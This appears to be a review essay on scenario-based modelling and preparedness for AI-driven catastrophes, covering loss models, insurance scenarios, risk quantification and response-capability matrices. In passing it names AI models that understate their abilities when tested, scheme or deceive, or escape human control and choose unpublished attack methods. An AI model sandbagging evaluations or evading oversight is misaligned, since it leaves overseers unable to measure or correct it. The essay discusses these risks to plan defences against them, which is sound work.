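Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those that "God alone knows". A new narrative moves an event from unknown to imagined, and the event becomes observed if it happens. The researchers assume that nobody forgets an event, so events never move back.

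Each narrative is a graph whose points are events and whose arrows run from earlier events to later ones. Each arrow is labelled with the actor (a person, a machine or nature) and the action. Each event also has a context, such as the weather or the number of people nearby. The graph must include every relevant step.

In one example, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent, makes it in a laboratory and spreads it through New York subway trains carrying 5,000 people. The pivotal point, where a different action would have prevented the disaster, is the terrorist's request to the AI. If a monitoring system had noticed it, security agencies could have checked laboratories and warned passengers. An author who applied the deletion test to find the core causal chain would identify the same point.

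### The loss model

For each kind of risk, Carpenter and colleagues treat losses as a trend plus noise minus random jumps:

X(t) = αt + σw(t) − (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t))

- X(t) is the total gain or loss after t years.
- α is the steady trend per year.
- w(t) is random noise with an average of zero and a variance of t, and σ sets its size.
- N(t) is the number of catastrophes in t years. On average there are λ a year.
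- Z₁ is the loss from the first catastrophe, Z₂ the loss from the second, and so on. Their average is ξ.

Mathematicians call this a Lévy process. Because its parts are added together, analysts can study the jumps separately from the trend and the noise. That suits emergency planning, which deals with sudden events. The expected loss from catastrophes is λ × ξ a year.

Suppose observed catastrophes cost an average of $0.2 billion a year. The agency imagines a new one, and the underwriters estimate that it has a 1-in-200 chance of happening each year and would cost $500 billion. The new scenario adds $500 billion / 200 = $2.5 billion to the expected annual cost, raising the total to $2.7 billion.

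An analyst who uses only observed events estimates λ by dividing the number of past events by the number of years, which gives zero for anything that has never happened. This analyst's total stays at $0.2 billion, about 7% of the other estimate.

Carpenter and colleagues also consider an analyst who notices some imagined risks without a formal process. If the analyst notices a share π of them, the shortfall is (1 − π)λξ. With π at 0.2, the analyst's total is $0.7 billion, which is $2 billion too low by their measure. They expect speculation to help most in the early rounds, because other analysts may gradually learn about the same dangers.

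The underwriters call the shortfall a "bias", but they measure it against their own estimate, not the true figure. By that standard, they could make the other analyst look biased by adding any imagined loss to their total. If the catastrophe's real chance were 1 in 20,000, it would add only $0.025 billion a year, for a true total of $0.225 billion. The analyst who ignored it would be too low by $0.025 billion, and the underwriters would be too high by almost $2.5 billion.

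The average also does not show how uneven the losses are. On average, the new catastrophe costs nothing in 199 years out of 200 and $500 billion in the other. The variance of the annual loss is λ(s² + ξ²), where s² is the variance in the size of a single catastrophe. (An earlier formula in the paper leaves out the square on ξ, presumably by mistake.) If every catastrophe costs exactly $500 billion, s² is zero and the standard deviation is about $35 billion, 14 times the average. An insurer that collected $2.5 billion a year would need 200 years to save enough to cover one catastrophe.

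### Why writers should not set the odds

People who have spent weeks making a story convincing are likely to be convinced by it themselves. In the Istanbul experiment, adding even one event raised estimates. Underwriters who did not help write a narrative can more easily judge it frightening but almost impossible.

Separating the writers from the underwriters only works if the underwriters keep calm. Carpenter and colleagues consider a regulator who would delay or ban an AI system if its expected losses passed a red line. Suppose the line is $10 billion a year. If nervous underwriters gave the $500 billion catastrophe a 1-in-20 chance instead of 1 in 200, the total would jump from $2.7 billion to $25.2 billion, and the regulator would delay or ban the system because of their mistake. A regulator who had never commissioned the narrative would have done better. The separation helps if the writers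 are anxious and the underwriters sceptical. The model assumes the underwriters have good judgement, so it cannot show which case is more likely.

Complete separation would also have a drawback, because underwriters who misread a narrative would price the wrong event. The agency could answer their written questions, as long as everyone saw the answers and the agency did not comment on the odds.

### The bomb in Atlanta

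American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act requires them to answer a government "data call" that includes invented attacks. Carpenter and colleagues reproduce one in which a car bomb scatters radioactive caesium from a street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023, and the wind carries it about ten kilometres north-east. Each insurer estimates what it would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and the medical treatment of workers.

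No such attack has happened, but insurers can estimate what one would cost because they know which buildings and employers they cover in the area. This is good evidence that underwriters can do the easier half of dark speculation, estimating the cost of an imagined event. It is almost no evidence that they can estimate the event's likelihood, which the data call doesn't cover.

Even the cost of an AI crisis would be harder to estimate. An insurer can find every client within ten kilometres of a street corner, but it may not know which clients, or which of their suppliers, depend on a particular AI model.

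Carpenter and colleagues want "thick" narratives, full of causes, alternatives and possible countermeasures. In their model, extra detail makes a narrative more expensive but reduces the error in the estimated loss. It also gives officials more places to intervene. Their preference for detail seems to conflict with the case for short narratives, since every added detail makes a story less likely.

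The Atlanta example shows that the conflict can be resolved by using the detailed story to estimate the damage and the general event to estimate the odds. An underwriter needs the street corner and the wind direction to calculate the damage, but including such details in the probability estimate makes the risk look far too small. Suppose the chance of a dirty bomb attack somewhere in the United States is 1 in 500 a year, and that it is equally likely to strike any of 50 cities on any of 250 working days. The chance of an attack on Atlanta on one particular day is then 1 in 6.25 million. If the damage would be $50 billion, the expected loss is $100 million a year for the general event and $8,000 for the Atlanta scenario. A government that used the second figure would wrongly conclude that it could ignore dirty bombs.

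The agency should therefore ask how likely the core causal chain is and how much the crisis would cost in several detailed versions. In the payments crisis, underwriters would estimate the chance that a faulty update leaves a million households unable to buy food. They would then estimate the cost if it happened just before Christmas and if it happened in summer, and average the two, weighted by how likely each version is.

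### Can underwriters price what nobody has seen?

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that imagined losses have no "reality check". Their model assumes that underwriters' errors in estimating a loss average out to zero. That is doubtful for losses and even more doubtful for tiny probabilities, where random mistakes tend to push estimates upwards. Underwriters of ordinary risks improve by comparing their estimates with actual claims, but most would retire before they could do this for a 1-in-200-year catastrophe.

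People can also forget an imagined event, so an archived narrative helps only if someone is responsible for using it. Britain had the lessons of Exercise Alice on file and was still unprepared for COVID-19.

Estimates from different narratives are also hard to add up, because the narratives can overlap. Suppose the agency writes a second story with the same expected loss of $2.5 billion a year. If it describes a separate catastrophe, the total is $5 billion a year, but if it is another version of the first, the total is still $2.5 billion. Carpenter and colleagues add the narratives within a category in one formula and average them in another. Adding would let writers raise the total by writing more versions of the same story, while averaging would understate the total when the catastrophes are separate. The agency has to decide which narratives describe the same event before it combines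 their estimates.

The model also assumes that catastrophes arrive independently and at a steady rate. Real attacks are more likely to cluster, since criminals reuse a method that works, and a new AI model can suddenly raise the danger. Carpenter and colleagues accept this and think a more complicated model could handle it.

Publishing the narratives is also a concern. Terrorists could learn from them, and an AI system trying to escape human control might read them and choose a method that nobody had written about. Some narratives would therefore have to stay secret, which would make it harder for outsiders to correct them.

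The agency would also have to decide when to stop writing narratives. In theory, it should write another as long as the benefit exceeds the cost of writing and underwriting it, but the benefit depends on catastrophes that nobody has yet imagined.

A technique that ecologists use to count animals might give a rough idea of how many catastrophes scenario-builders have missed. Suppose two teams work separately and each lists 20 catastrophes, ten of which appear on both lists. Each team has found half of the other's list, so each has perhaps found half of all the possible catastrophes, which would make 40 in total. Together they have listed 30, so about ten are missing. This estimate would be too low if the teams tended to miss the same catastrophes, and it would not show how likely or harmful the missing ones were. It would still be better than no estimate, because analysts who have quantified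 many scenarios may come to believe that few remain, a danger that Carpenter and colleagues mention themselves.

"Dark Speculation" argues that the best way to find out whether its method is useful is to try it. A fair trial would need a comparison. Organisers could give half of the underwriters a full narrative and the other half a one-sentence description of the same event, then see whether the story changed their odds. They could also include more common events, such as week-long cloud outages, so that some estimates could be checked within a few years.

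### Lloyd's and the $3.5 trillion cyber attack

Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has gone further than the data call by publishing likelihoods as well as losses. It worked with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies on nine scenarios of rare disasters, including a geopolitical conflict and a failure of food supplies. *Lloyd's systemic risk scenario reveals global economy exposed to $3.5trn* (2023) describes a cyber attack on a major financial payments system, a scenario that resembles the payments crisis but doesn't involve AI.

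The scenario comes in three severities. The losses are reductions in the world's economic output over five years.

| Severity | Loss | Stated probability | Stated return period | Chance within five years, from the return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | $2.2 trillion | 3.32% | 30 years | 15.6% |
| Severe | About $9 trillion | 0.50% | 200 years | 2.5% |
| Extreme | $16 trillion | 0.12% | 1,000 years | 0.5% |

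Lloyd's does not state the middle loss in its announcement, but readers can calculate it from the $3.5 trillion average, which weights each severity by its probability.

Lloyd's describes these probabilities as chances over the next five years, but they match the chances for a single year. The last column shows how much higher the five-year chances would be.

The same confusion affects the expected loss of $140 billion. The three probabilities add up to 3.94%, and 3.94% of $3.5 trillion is $138 billion, so the multiplication is right. But Lloyd's defines the probabilities as five-year figures in its glossary and also calls the result the "average annual loss". The world should expect to lose about $140 billion a year if the return periods are correct, but about $28 billion a year if the five-year label is correct.

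Using three severities is still useful because it shows where the expected loss comes from. The mildest version contributes about $73 billion of the $138 billion, the middle one about $46 billion and the worst about $19 billion. A single narrative of the worst version, a $16 trillion attack, would have drawn attention to the one that adds least to the expected loss, though it may be the most important one for a government worried about collapse.

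The probabilities themselves are harder to judge, because Lloyd's says only that they are based on "several risk factors", so a critic cannot tell which assumption to dispute. Lloyd's offers the scenarios as general information, not as a replacement for the disaster scenarios it requires insurers in its market to run.

Losses on this scale are also outside underwriters' experience. Insurers collected just over $9 billion in cyber premiums worldwide in 2022, and the average loss in the scenario is almost 400 times that. Underwriters are used to losses that a contract defines and caps. To price a disaster for a whole society, they would need help from economists and from engineers who know how the systems fail.

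### Building an estimate step by step

Another approach is to divide a narrative into parts that experts can estimate separately. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* does this in six steps:

1. Choose a few scenarios that represent a larger set. For cyber attacks, combining types of attacker, target and method gives about 560 possibilities.
2. Divide each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.
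3. Estimate these values for attackers who make little or no use of AI, drawing on past cases.
4. Choose tests of AI ability that are relevant to each value.
5. Ask experts how each value would change if attackers had an AI system that could pass tests of a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers in a computer simulation that repeatedly picks values from the experts' ranges.

Estimating each factor in a scenario separately can reveal a danger that is hard to see in the story. Suppose 20 criminal groups each make five attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success causes $50 million in damage. The expected damage is 20 × 5 × 0.02 × $50 million = $100 million a year. With AI, there might be 30 groups making eight attempts each, with a 4% success rate and $60 million in damage per success. The expected damage would then be $576 million a year, almost six times as high, even though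 no single factor more than doubled.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* also reports a small check on whether expert reviewers examine the numbers. The researchers secretly replaced three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert and gave false reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the check involved only one person and a subject with plenty of past cases, and a reviewer might not recognise a false number for an unprecedented crisis.

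*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine kinds of attack. The AI available in October 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of them. It lowered the estimate in the other two, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies.

The method may partly explain the falls. Language models playing experts supplied the estimates for eight of the nine scenarios, including these two. Their responses suggested that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the original estimates. Cutting off a long tail of very large losses lowers the average even if the estimated harm of a typical attack has not fallen.

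Human experts estimated only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, and language models estimated it too. The two groups' probabilities differed by only 6% on average, but the models' figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so if one group's figures for attackers, attempts and damage are each half the other's, its total is an eighth as large. In the study, human experts sometimes expected AI to increase risk by more than ten times as much as the models did.

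The researchers wisely advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They think the numbers are more useful for comparing risks and for showing experts where they disagree. Another advantage is that such models can be proved wrong. If one predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, its developers have a specific error to explain.

The method is weakest for the crises that worry planners most. It favours scenarios with historical precedents, on the grounds that completely new ones make up little of the risk over the next 12 months. Experts give a range for the average loss, so the total may not reflect rare, enormous losses. The researchers recommend modelling those losses separately and accept that wholly new threats need a different approach.

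Analysts can add a "leak" probability to a fault tree to account for routes to disaster that nobody has listed. Suppose an attacker could get into a power company in two known ways, with chances of 1% and 2%. If these are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or 2.98%. A leak of 1% raises this to 3.95%. The researchers set the leak to zero for simplicity. Nobody can measure the right value, but zero is almost certainly too low. Publishing the total for several leak values would at least show how much it depends on the leak.

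### Obstacles that remain

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to list obstacles to better models. Since no team can model every scenario, many current risk totals may be lower bounds. A lower bound can still help officials compare two safeguards, but it cannot show that an AI system is safe, because the missing scenarios might be the ones that matter.

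Most models also treat their values as independent, although an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others. Suppose an attack has three steps, and attackers are equally likely to have a strong AI system or a weak one. Each step succeeds 90% of the time with the strong system and 10% with the weak one, so each has a 50% chance overall. An analyst who treats the steps as independent would estimate that the attack has a 12.5% chance of success. The true chance is 36.5%, because the strong system usually succeeds at all three steps. Describing these connections takes a lot of work, since five values form ten pairs and ten values form 45.

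The models also tend to describe a single point in time, but attackers and defenders respond to each other, sometimes within hours. Estimating the risk without AI may also become harder, because once nearly all attackers use AI, researchers will have few recent attacks without it to study. Incident reports often do not record whether AI was involved, which adds to the difficulty.

The hardest obstacle is that nobody can check a model of an unprecedented catastrophe against a real case. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of the model instead. In the payments crisis, for example, a timed drill could measure how many frozen accounts the clerks can clear in a day. Varying the uncertain values can show whether a conclusion is stable, but not whether the model leaves out the most important cause.

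Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different assumptions and comparing their results. One model might estimate annual damage at $1 billion and another at $20 billion, but in both, trained staff might reduce the damage more than a second supplier would. That shared result could be enough to choose between the two measures, though not to decide how much to spend.

They also favour sharing a model's general structure widely while giving sensitive details only to trusted experts. This would suit dark speculation better than publishing every narrative in full. An agency could release an attack's core causal chain and estimated cost without the instructions a criminal would need.

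Participants in the workshop generally thought that teams should update a model when the evidence changes, not just once a year. To do this, teams need to record the assumptions behind each number. The estimate for the double failure of payments and power, for example, assumes that payment firms and grid operators use the same AI model. If the grid operators switched to another supplier, the team would know which probability to recalculate.

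## How do scenarios become decisions about what to prepare?

Whether a government should prepare for the most likely AI crisis on its list depends on what else it could buy with the money. Suppose officials can afford only one of two measures. A specialised measure would prevent £10 billion of damage in the most likely crisis but do nothing in three others, while a broad measure would prevent £5 billion in any of the four. The broad measure has the higher expected benefit unless the most likely crisis is more probable than the other three combined. Officials could probably agree on that comparison even if they disagreed about all four probabilities.

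Lempert (2025) argues in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that searching for predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous. In the usual approach, "predict then act", analysts ask what the future will be like, then which decision suits it best, and only then how much that decision depends on the forecast. Lempert contrasts this with "agree on decisions", in which analysts start from a proposed plan, look for futures in which it fails, and improve it.

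### Robust decision making

Robust decision making is a method of this second kind. It grew out of arguments at RAND about computer simulations of combat. When Britain sent a task force to the Falkland Islands in 1982, sceptics challenged RAND's modellers to forecast the war before the ships arrived. The modellers declined, saying their simulations were meant for insight, not prediction. The researchers who later developed the method thought this was the wrong test, because a model that cannot predict a war may still help a commander decide which forces to take.

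The method has six steps:

1. State the goal and propose a plan.
2. List the uncertainties that could affect whether the plan works.
3. Test the plan in many combinations of those uncertainties.
4. Find out what the failures have in common.
5. Change the plan and test it again.
6. Compare the plans and choose between their costs and weaknesses.

In the payments crisis, the goal might be to pay everyone within ten days, and the plan might be to make firms keep 2,000 trained clerks. Officials don't know how many accounts the fault would freeze or how many a clerk could clear in a day. Testing four values of one against three of the other gives 12 futures:

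| Accounts frozen | 20 cleared per clerk per day | 40 per day | 60 per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | Works | Works | Works |
| 500,000 | Fails | Works | Works |
| 1 million | Fails | Fails | Works |
| 2 million | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The plan works in six of the 12. The more useful finding is that the clerks fall behind when clearing the frozen accounts would take one clerk more than 20,000 days. Doubling the number of clerks would make the plan work in nine. Firms could instead keep an offline copy of last month's payments and repeat them, which would work in all 12 because nobody would have to clear the accounts first.

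The table varies only the conditions that matter to clerks, so the officials now need to consider futures in which the offline copy could also fail, such as one where an attacker corrupted the payment records months earlier. Real studies use computers to test thousands of futures and identify the conditions that lead to failure, but the computers can vary only the conditions that people specify.

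A robust plan does reasonably well in many futures compared with the alternatives, though it may not be the best in any of them. It also has "load-bearing" assumptions, meaning the plan would fail if they proved false. One is that the records in the offline copy are clean, since the copy is useless otherwise. Officials could make that assumption safer by storing the copy where AI agents cannot change it, keep some clerks in case it proves false, and test each month whether the records are still usable.

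### Adaptive pathways and signposts

Some measures are too expensive to buy before they are needed. Planners can handle these with an adaptive pathway, in which they take a few actions now and prepare others to start only if conditions change. They monitor those conditions through indicators called signposts. When a signpost reaches an agreed trigger value, they review the plan or start the next action.

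Water planners in the Netherlands and on the Thames have used this approach. Auckland Council explains its version with the example of rising seas. If floods become more frequent than an agreed trigger, the city has to change what it is doing before serious damage occurs.

To build a pathway, planners work out when the current plan would stop being good enough, which actions could replace it and how long each would take. Suppose manual processing stops being an adequate backup once 60% of payments depend on one supplier's model. The share is 30% today and rises by ten percentage points a year, and training enough extra clerks takes 18 months. Officials have to start training when the share reaches 45%, because it will reach 60% a year and a half later.

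AI makes the timing harder because it can spread much faster than the sea rises. If the share started to grow by 20 points a year, it would go from 45% to 60% in nine months, and the clerks would be ready nine months too late. The trigger would have to be 30%, which the share has already reached. Officials should watch how quickly a signpost changes as well as its level.

Rare disasters make poor signposts, because a country could wait decades for one and learn little from its absence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators that organisations could monitor instead, including scheming, manipulation and deception by AI systems. These are sensible things to monitor, but Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that a model may recognise a test and understate its harmful abilities. A reassuring result is therefore weaker evidence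 than an alarming one, and planners also need signposts that an AI system cannot easily influence, such as how long clerks take to complete a drill.

### From a story to a response capability

Robust decision making and adaptive pathways both need a list of possible actions. Readers of a crisis narrative can draw up this list by asking, at each step, what a government would need to be able to do.

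*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) bases recommendations on three scenarios set in the United States: a loss of control, the theft of a powerful model's weights, and a biological weapon that users develop after getting round a model's safeguards. In the loss-of-control scenario, some employees of an AI company realise that its new system could threaten national security, but they don't know whom in government to tell. They need a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency. The paper also recommends regular drills and resident inspectors at AI companies, like those at nuclear plants.

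Three scenarios are enough to find gaps but not to decide which gap to close first, because a fourth might require different preparations. Mengesha and colleagues designed their 2026 pilot to compare response capabilities across a much larger set of scenarios.

The team divided each of its four classes of crisis along three yes-or-no axes, which gives eight combinations per class. For biological attacks, the axes are whether someone intends the harm, whether the user is authorised to use the AI for that purpose, and whether access to the AI is concentrated in a few hands. The team looked for scenarios across all the combinations to avoid collecting only the most familiar stories. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, it chose the most severe. The paper lists the total as 28 scenarios in one place and 29 in another.

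A response capability, in the pilot, is a function applied to a target, such as "contain" and "AI models", or "contain" and "computing power". The team listed 65. For each scenario, a rater judges a capability on five criteria:

- **Applicable:** does the scenario create a need for it?
- **Deployable:** could a competent government improvise it in time?
- **Necessary:** would the response fail without it because nothing else could take its place?
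- **Effectiveness:** how much would it change the outcome, from 1 (negligible) to 3 (major)?
- **Side effects:** how much harm would using it do, from 1 (only money and effort) to 3 (severe)?

Raters write down their reasons before they give scores. They also fix the moment in the scenario when the government would act. This is the earliest point at which the need exists, a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and the action could still reach its target. Without this rule, a rater could imagine officials issuing a shutdown order before anyone has noticed the problem, which would make the order look far more effective.

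### Two decision rules

Here is an invented matrix with three response capabilities and three scenarios. The scenarios are the payments crisis (severity 1, national), a pandemic from an AI-designed virus (severity 2, global catastrophe), and an AI model that has escaped human control (severity 3, threatening human survival).

| Response capability | Scenario and severity | Applicable | Deployable | Necessary | Effectiveness | Side effects |
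|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate agencies | Payments, 1 | Yes | No | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| Coordinate agencies | Virus, 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| Coordinate agencies | Escaped model, 3 | Yes | No | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| Pay emergency cash | Payments, 1 | Yes | No | No | 3 | 1 |
| Pay emergency cash | Virus, 2 | Yes | Yes | No | 2 | 1 |
| Pay emergency cash | Escaped model, 3 | Yes | No | No | 1 | 1 |
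| Shut down data centres | Payments, 1 | No | | | | |
| Shut down data centres | Virus, 2 | No | | | | |
| Shut down data centres | Escaped model, 3 | Yes | No | Yes | 3 | 3 |

The "no regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability is applicable and scores at least 2 for effectiveness and at most 2 for side effects. The "worst case only" rule counts the scenarios with a severity of 3 in which the capability is necessary and scores at least 2 for effectiveness.

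| Response capability | No regret | Worst case only |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate agencies | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Pay emergency cash | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Shut down data centres | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Both rules favour coordination, so ministers could start on that before deciding how much weight to give the worst case. They would have to decide before buying anything else, because one rule ranks emergency cash second and the other ranks a data-centre shutdown equal with coordination. Neither rule uses the "deployable" column, which shows which capabilities ministers have to build in advance. In this matrix, they would have time to improvise only in the pandemic.

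The name "no regret" is too strong, because the rule counts successes and does not subtract failures. A capability could pass in 20 scenarios, do severe harm in three others and still rank near the top. Officials should look at the failures separately.

Rating capabilities one at a time also hides how they work together. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that governments should be resilient to the side effects of containment as well as to the AI itself. Shutting down data centres could stop wages and benefits, so emergency cash might make a shutdown tolerable. The matrix gives cash the lowest effectiveness score against an escaped model because cash alone would not stop it.

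### What the pilot found, and how far to trust it

Mengesha and colleagues had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. They present the results as an illustration of what the method could show. Two ratings are too few to show how much experts would disagree. The same small team chose the scenarios, listed the capabilities and gave the ratings.

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries led nearly every ranking, which suggests that a government could start with them before agreeing on its attitude to risk. But when the team counted only capabilities that could decisively change the outcome, mobilising institutions met that standard in just 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use met it in 32%, the highest share of any capability.

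Coordination may rank highly partly because the term is so broad. Almost any emergency requires institutions to work together, whereas few require someone to switch off a particular set of computers. The paper's practical suggestions are more useful to a minister, who can't buy "coordination". It suggests two low-cost steps, naming a lead institution for each class of crisis and checking which contacts with AI companies and allied regulators would work in an emergency.

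Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If all 12 are necessary and each has an independent 90% chance of working, the whole response has a 28% chance of working. A government that builds 11 of them may have spent a great deal for nothing. This is a problem for any ranking of individual capabilities, because the right choice could be to buy the complete set. But the count of 12 depends heavily on which 13 capabilities the team rated. Four of them were ways of containing AI or the systems it runs on, which loss-of-control scenarios are almost bound to require. Those four were also the only capabilities that the worst scenarios required and the global catastrophes did not.

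The classes differed more in what a government could improvise than in what they required. The team estimated the gap between what was required and what could be improvised at 62% for loss of control, 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyber attacks. The smaller gaps for biological and cyber attacks are plausible, since most countries already have public health agencies and cyber security teams. In one scenario about winning the race to human-level AI, none of the 13 items on the list was indispensable, so either the list is missing something or an emergency response is the wrong remedy.

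The team also checked its library against the British government's five AI futures for 2030. Every scenario fitted at least two of them, so officials can't easily dismiss any scenario as outside the range their own government considers possible. However, the scenarios fitted Take-Off much better than Slow Burn, and the team gave half marks where a future would allow only a weaker version of a scenario. The check also doesn't measure how likely any of the futures is.

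### Why equal weights are still weights

Mengesha and colleagues leave the scenarios unweighted to avoid depending on forecasts. They acknowledge that each scenario therefore counts equally, so the kinds of scenario that appear most often have the most influence.

Suppose a scenario library has six cyber attacks, two biological attacks and two losses of control. A capability that helps only against cyber attacks passes in 60% of scenarios, and one that helps only against the other two classes passes in 40%. If the team keeps only two of the cyber attacks, the figures become 33% and 67%, and the ranking reverses even though the real-world risks haven't changed.

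Using the same axes for every scenario in a class makes such choices visible but not neutral. An intended attack and an accident get equal weight even if accidents are ten times as common, and choosing the more severe of two similar scenarios skews the library towards severe scenarios. Analysts can recalculate the ranking with equal weight for each class, then with weights from several experts who disagree. If the same capability stays at the top, the choice of weights matters little. Mengesha and colleagues do part of this by reporting the results for each class separately.

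In the United States, for example, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used 15 National Planning Scenarios to draw up a list of the capabilities the country needed. Twelve of the scenarios concerned terrorism, according to Mengesha and colleagues, so the list leaned towards what the country would need in a terrorist attack. That emphasis was understandable in the years after September 2001, but the set stayed fixed, and scenarios from the mid-2000s went on shaping the list long after the threats had changed. A review at agreed signposts could have prevented that.

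### The British assessment

UK officials use the National Capabilities Assessment to test 23 response capabilities against the country's reasonable worst-case scenarios, according to *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026). In 2026 the government set up a dedicated team to red-team the assessment for the first time, with support from the Government Office for Science. The government says it is acting on the findings, but the assessment is internal, so outsiders can't tell whether the red team found anything serious.

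The assessment examines whether the country could respond, which is closer to what AI crises require than a ranking by likelihood. But its worst cases come from the same national system that classifies AI as a chronic risk. Unless someone adds a suitable scenario, the assessment is unlikely to test whether anyone could find an escaped model and order the computers running it to be shut down. Mengesha and colleagues point out that no department is responsible for working out which capabilities an AI crisis would require.

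The government is changing the scenarios too. The Cabinet Office reports that the worst case for a pandemic, once based on influenza, now covers all five routes of transmission. It is also reviewing the national assessment so that it can consider several scenarios for one risk, with changes due from 2027. That would address the mistake Britain made before COVID-19. AI could be a good place to start, since a cyber attack by criminals and an accident at an AI supplier might cause similar damage but need different responses.

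### Plans and networks to build beforehand

Researchers at RAND took a narrower approach in October 2025. They argued for a loss-of-control response plan and outlined one. A plan for one class of crisis can go into detail that a matrix of 65 capabilities cannot, though it won't show which of its parts would help in other crises. Smith and colleagues report that players in RAND's game about rogue AI agents had also wanted a detailed plan before the crisis.

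Such a plan must specify when it takes effect. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response. Without them, officials could spend the first hours of a crisis arguing about whether it qualifies as an emergency.

Gruetzemacher divides loss-of-control incidents into those where regaining control would be extremely costly and those where it would be impossible. Response plans can't help in the impossible cases, so he wants governments to invest immediately in restricting what an AI system could attack. For the costly cases, he distinguishes circuit breakers, which are cheap to prepare now, from more drastic measures with high costs. A government can sensibly build the circuit breakers first and decide in advance who could authorize the drastic measures.

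Other countries would also have to be involved. In March 2026, Chatham House, a London think tank, recommended building the necessary networks before an AI crisis. It had examined the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyber attack and COVID-19, in which governments largely assembled their networks during the emergency.

Chatham House proposes drafting international agreements in advance. An amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators, was ready years before it had enough political support. Governments could then adopt it relatively quickly, in Kigali in 2016. An AI agreement could have a fixed core and optional parts, because nobody knows which kind of crisis will make it necessary. Chatham House also recommends emergency lines between governments, direct contact between technical experts, and rapid-response teams from the AI safety institutes of allied countries.

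Several of these measures are cheap and useful in many scenarios. Emergency powers are harder to judge. Chatham House wants them to take effect automatically under defined conditions, so that officials can demand data from companies or restrict an AI system without delay. It also wants courts and strict transparency rules to limit them. But a small group using AI to seize power could use these powers to shut down everyone else's systems. The pilot's "side effects" score covers the harm from using a capability as intended, so a matrix could easily miss the danger of its misuse.

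### The case for probabilities

A government that ignores likelihood can waste a lot of money. Suppose two measures each cost £1 billion and would prevent the same damage, but one is for a crisis with a 1-in-50 chance each year and the other is for a crisis with a 1-in-50,000 chance. An unweighted matrix counts each crisis as one scenario, even though the expected benefit of preparing for the likelier one is a thousand times as high.

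The "worst case only" rule is especially open to this objection. Someone can always imagine a worse catastrophe, so without any test of likelihood, the budget goes to the most extreme scenario anyone proposes. Even a team that avoids numbers roughly judges probability when it decides which scenarios are plausible enough to include.

Focusing on extremes can also distract from ordinary failures. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that many accidents, each well short of a national catastrophe, could together offset much of the benefit of AI. Fifty accidents a year at £100 million each would cost £5 billion. A £500 billion catastrophe with a 1-in-200 chance has an expected cost of £2.5 billion, half as much. Jackson sees resilience as a hedge because it is worth having in both cases.

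These are strong reasons to use probabilities, but they don't require a precise estimate for every scenario. In October 2025, RAND researchers examined what would have to be true for measures against AI risks to justify their costs. A simple way to do this is a break-even calculation. If a measure costs £50 million a year and would prevent £20 billion of damage in a crisis, its expected benefit exceeds its cost when the chance of that crisis is above 0.25% a year, or 1 in 400. Experts then only have to judge whether the chance is above or below that threshold.

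Sometimes the estimates will fall on both sides of the break-even point. With a 1-in-200 chance, the measure is worth £100 million a year, and with a 1-in-100,000 chance it is worth £200,000. More discussion may not close a gap that large, but the measure may have other benefits. One of the think tank IFP's criteria for near-term policy on automated AI research is that a measure should have some value even if the feared danger proves unlikely. If trained clerks also saved £60 million a year by shortening everyday outages, they would pay for themselves under either estimate. If they saved only £10 million, officials could train a smaller number now and agree on which signpost would lead them to train the rest.
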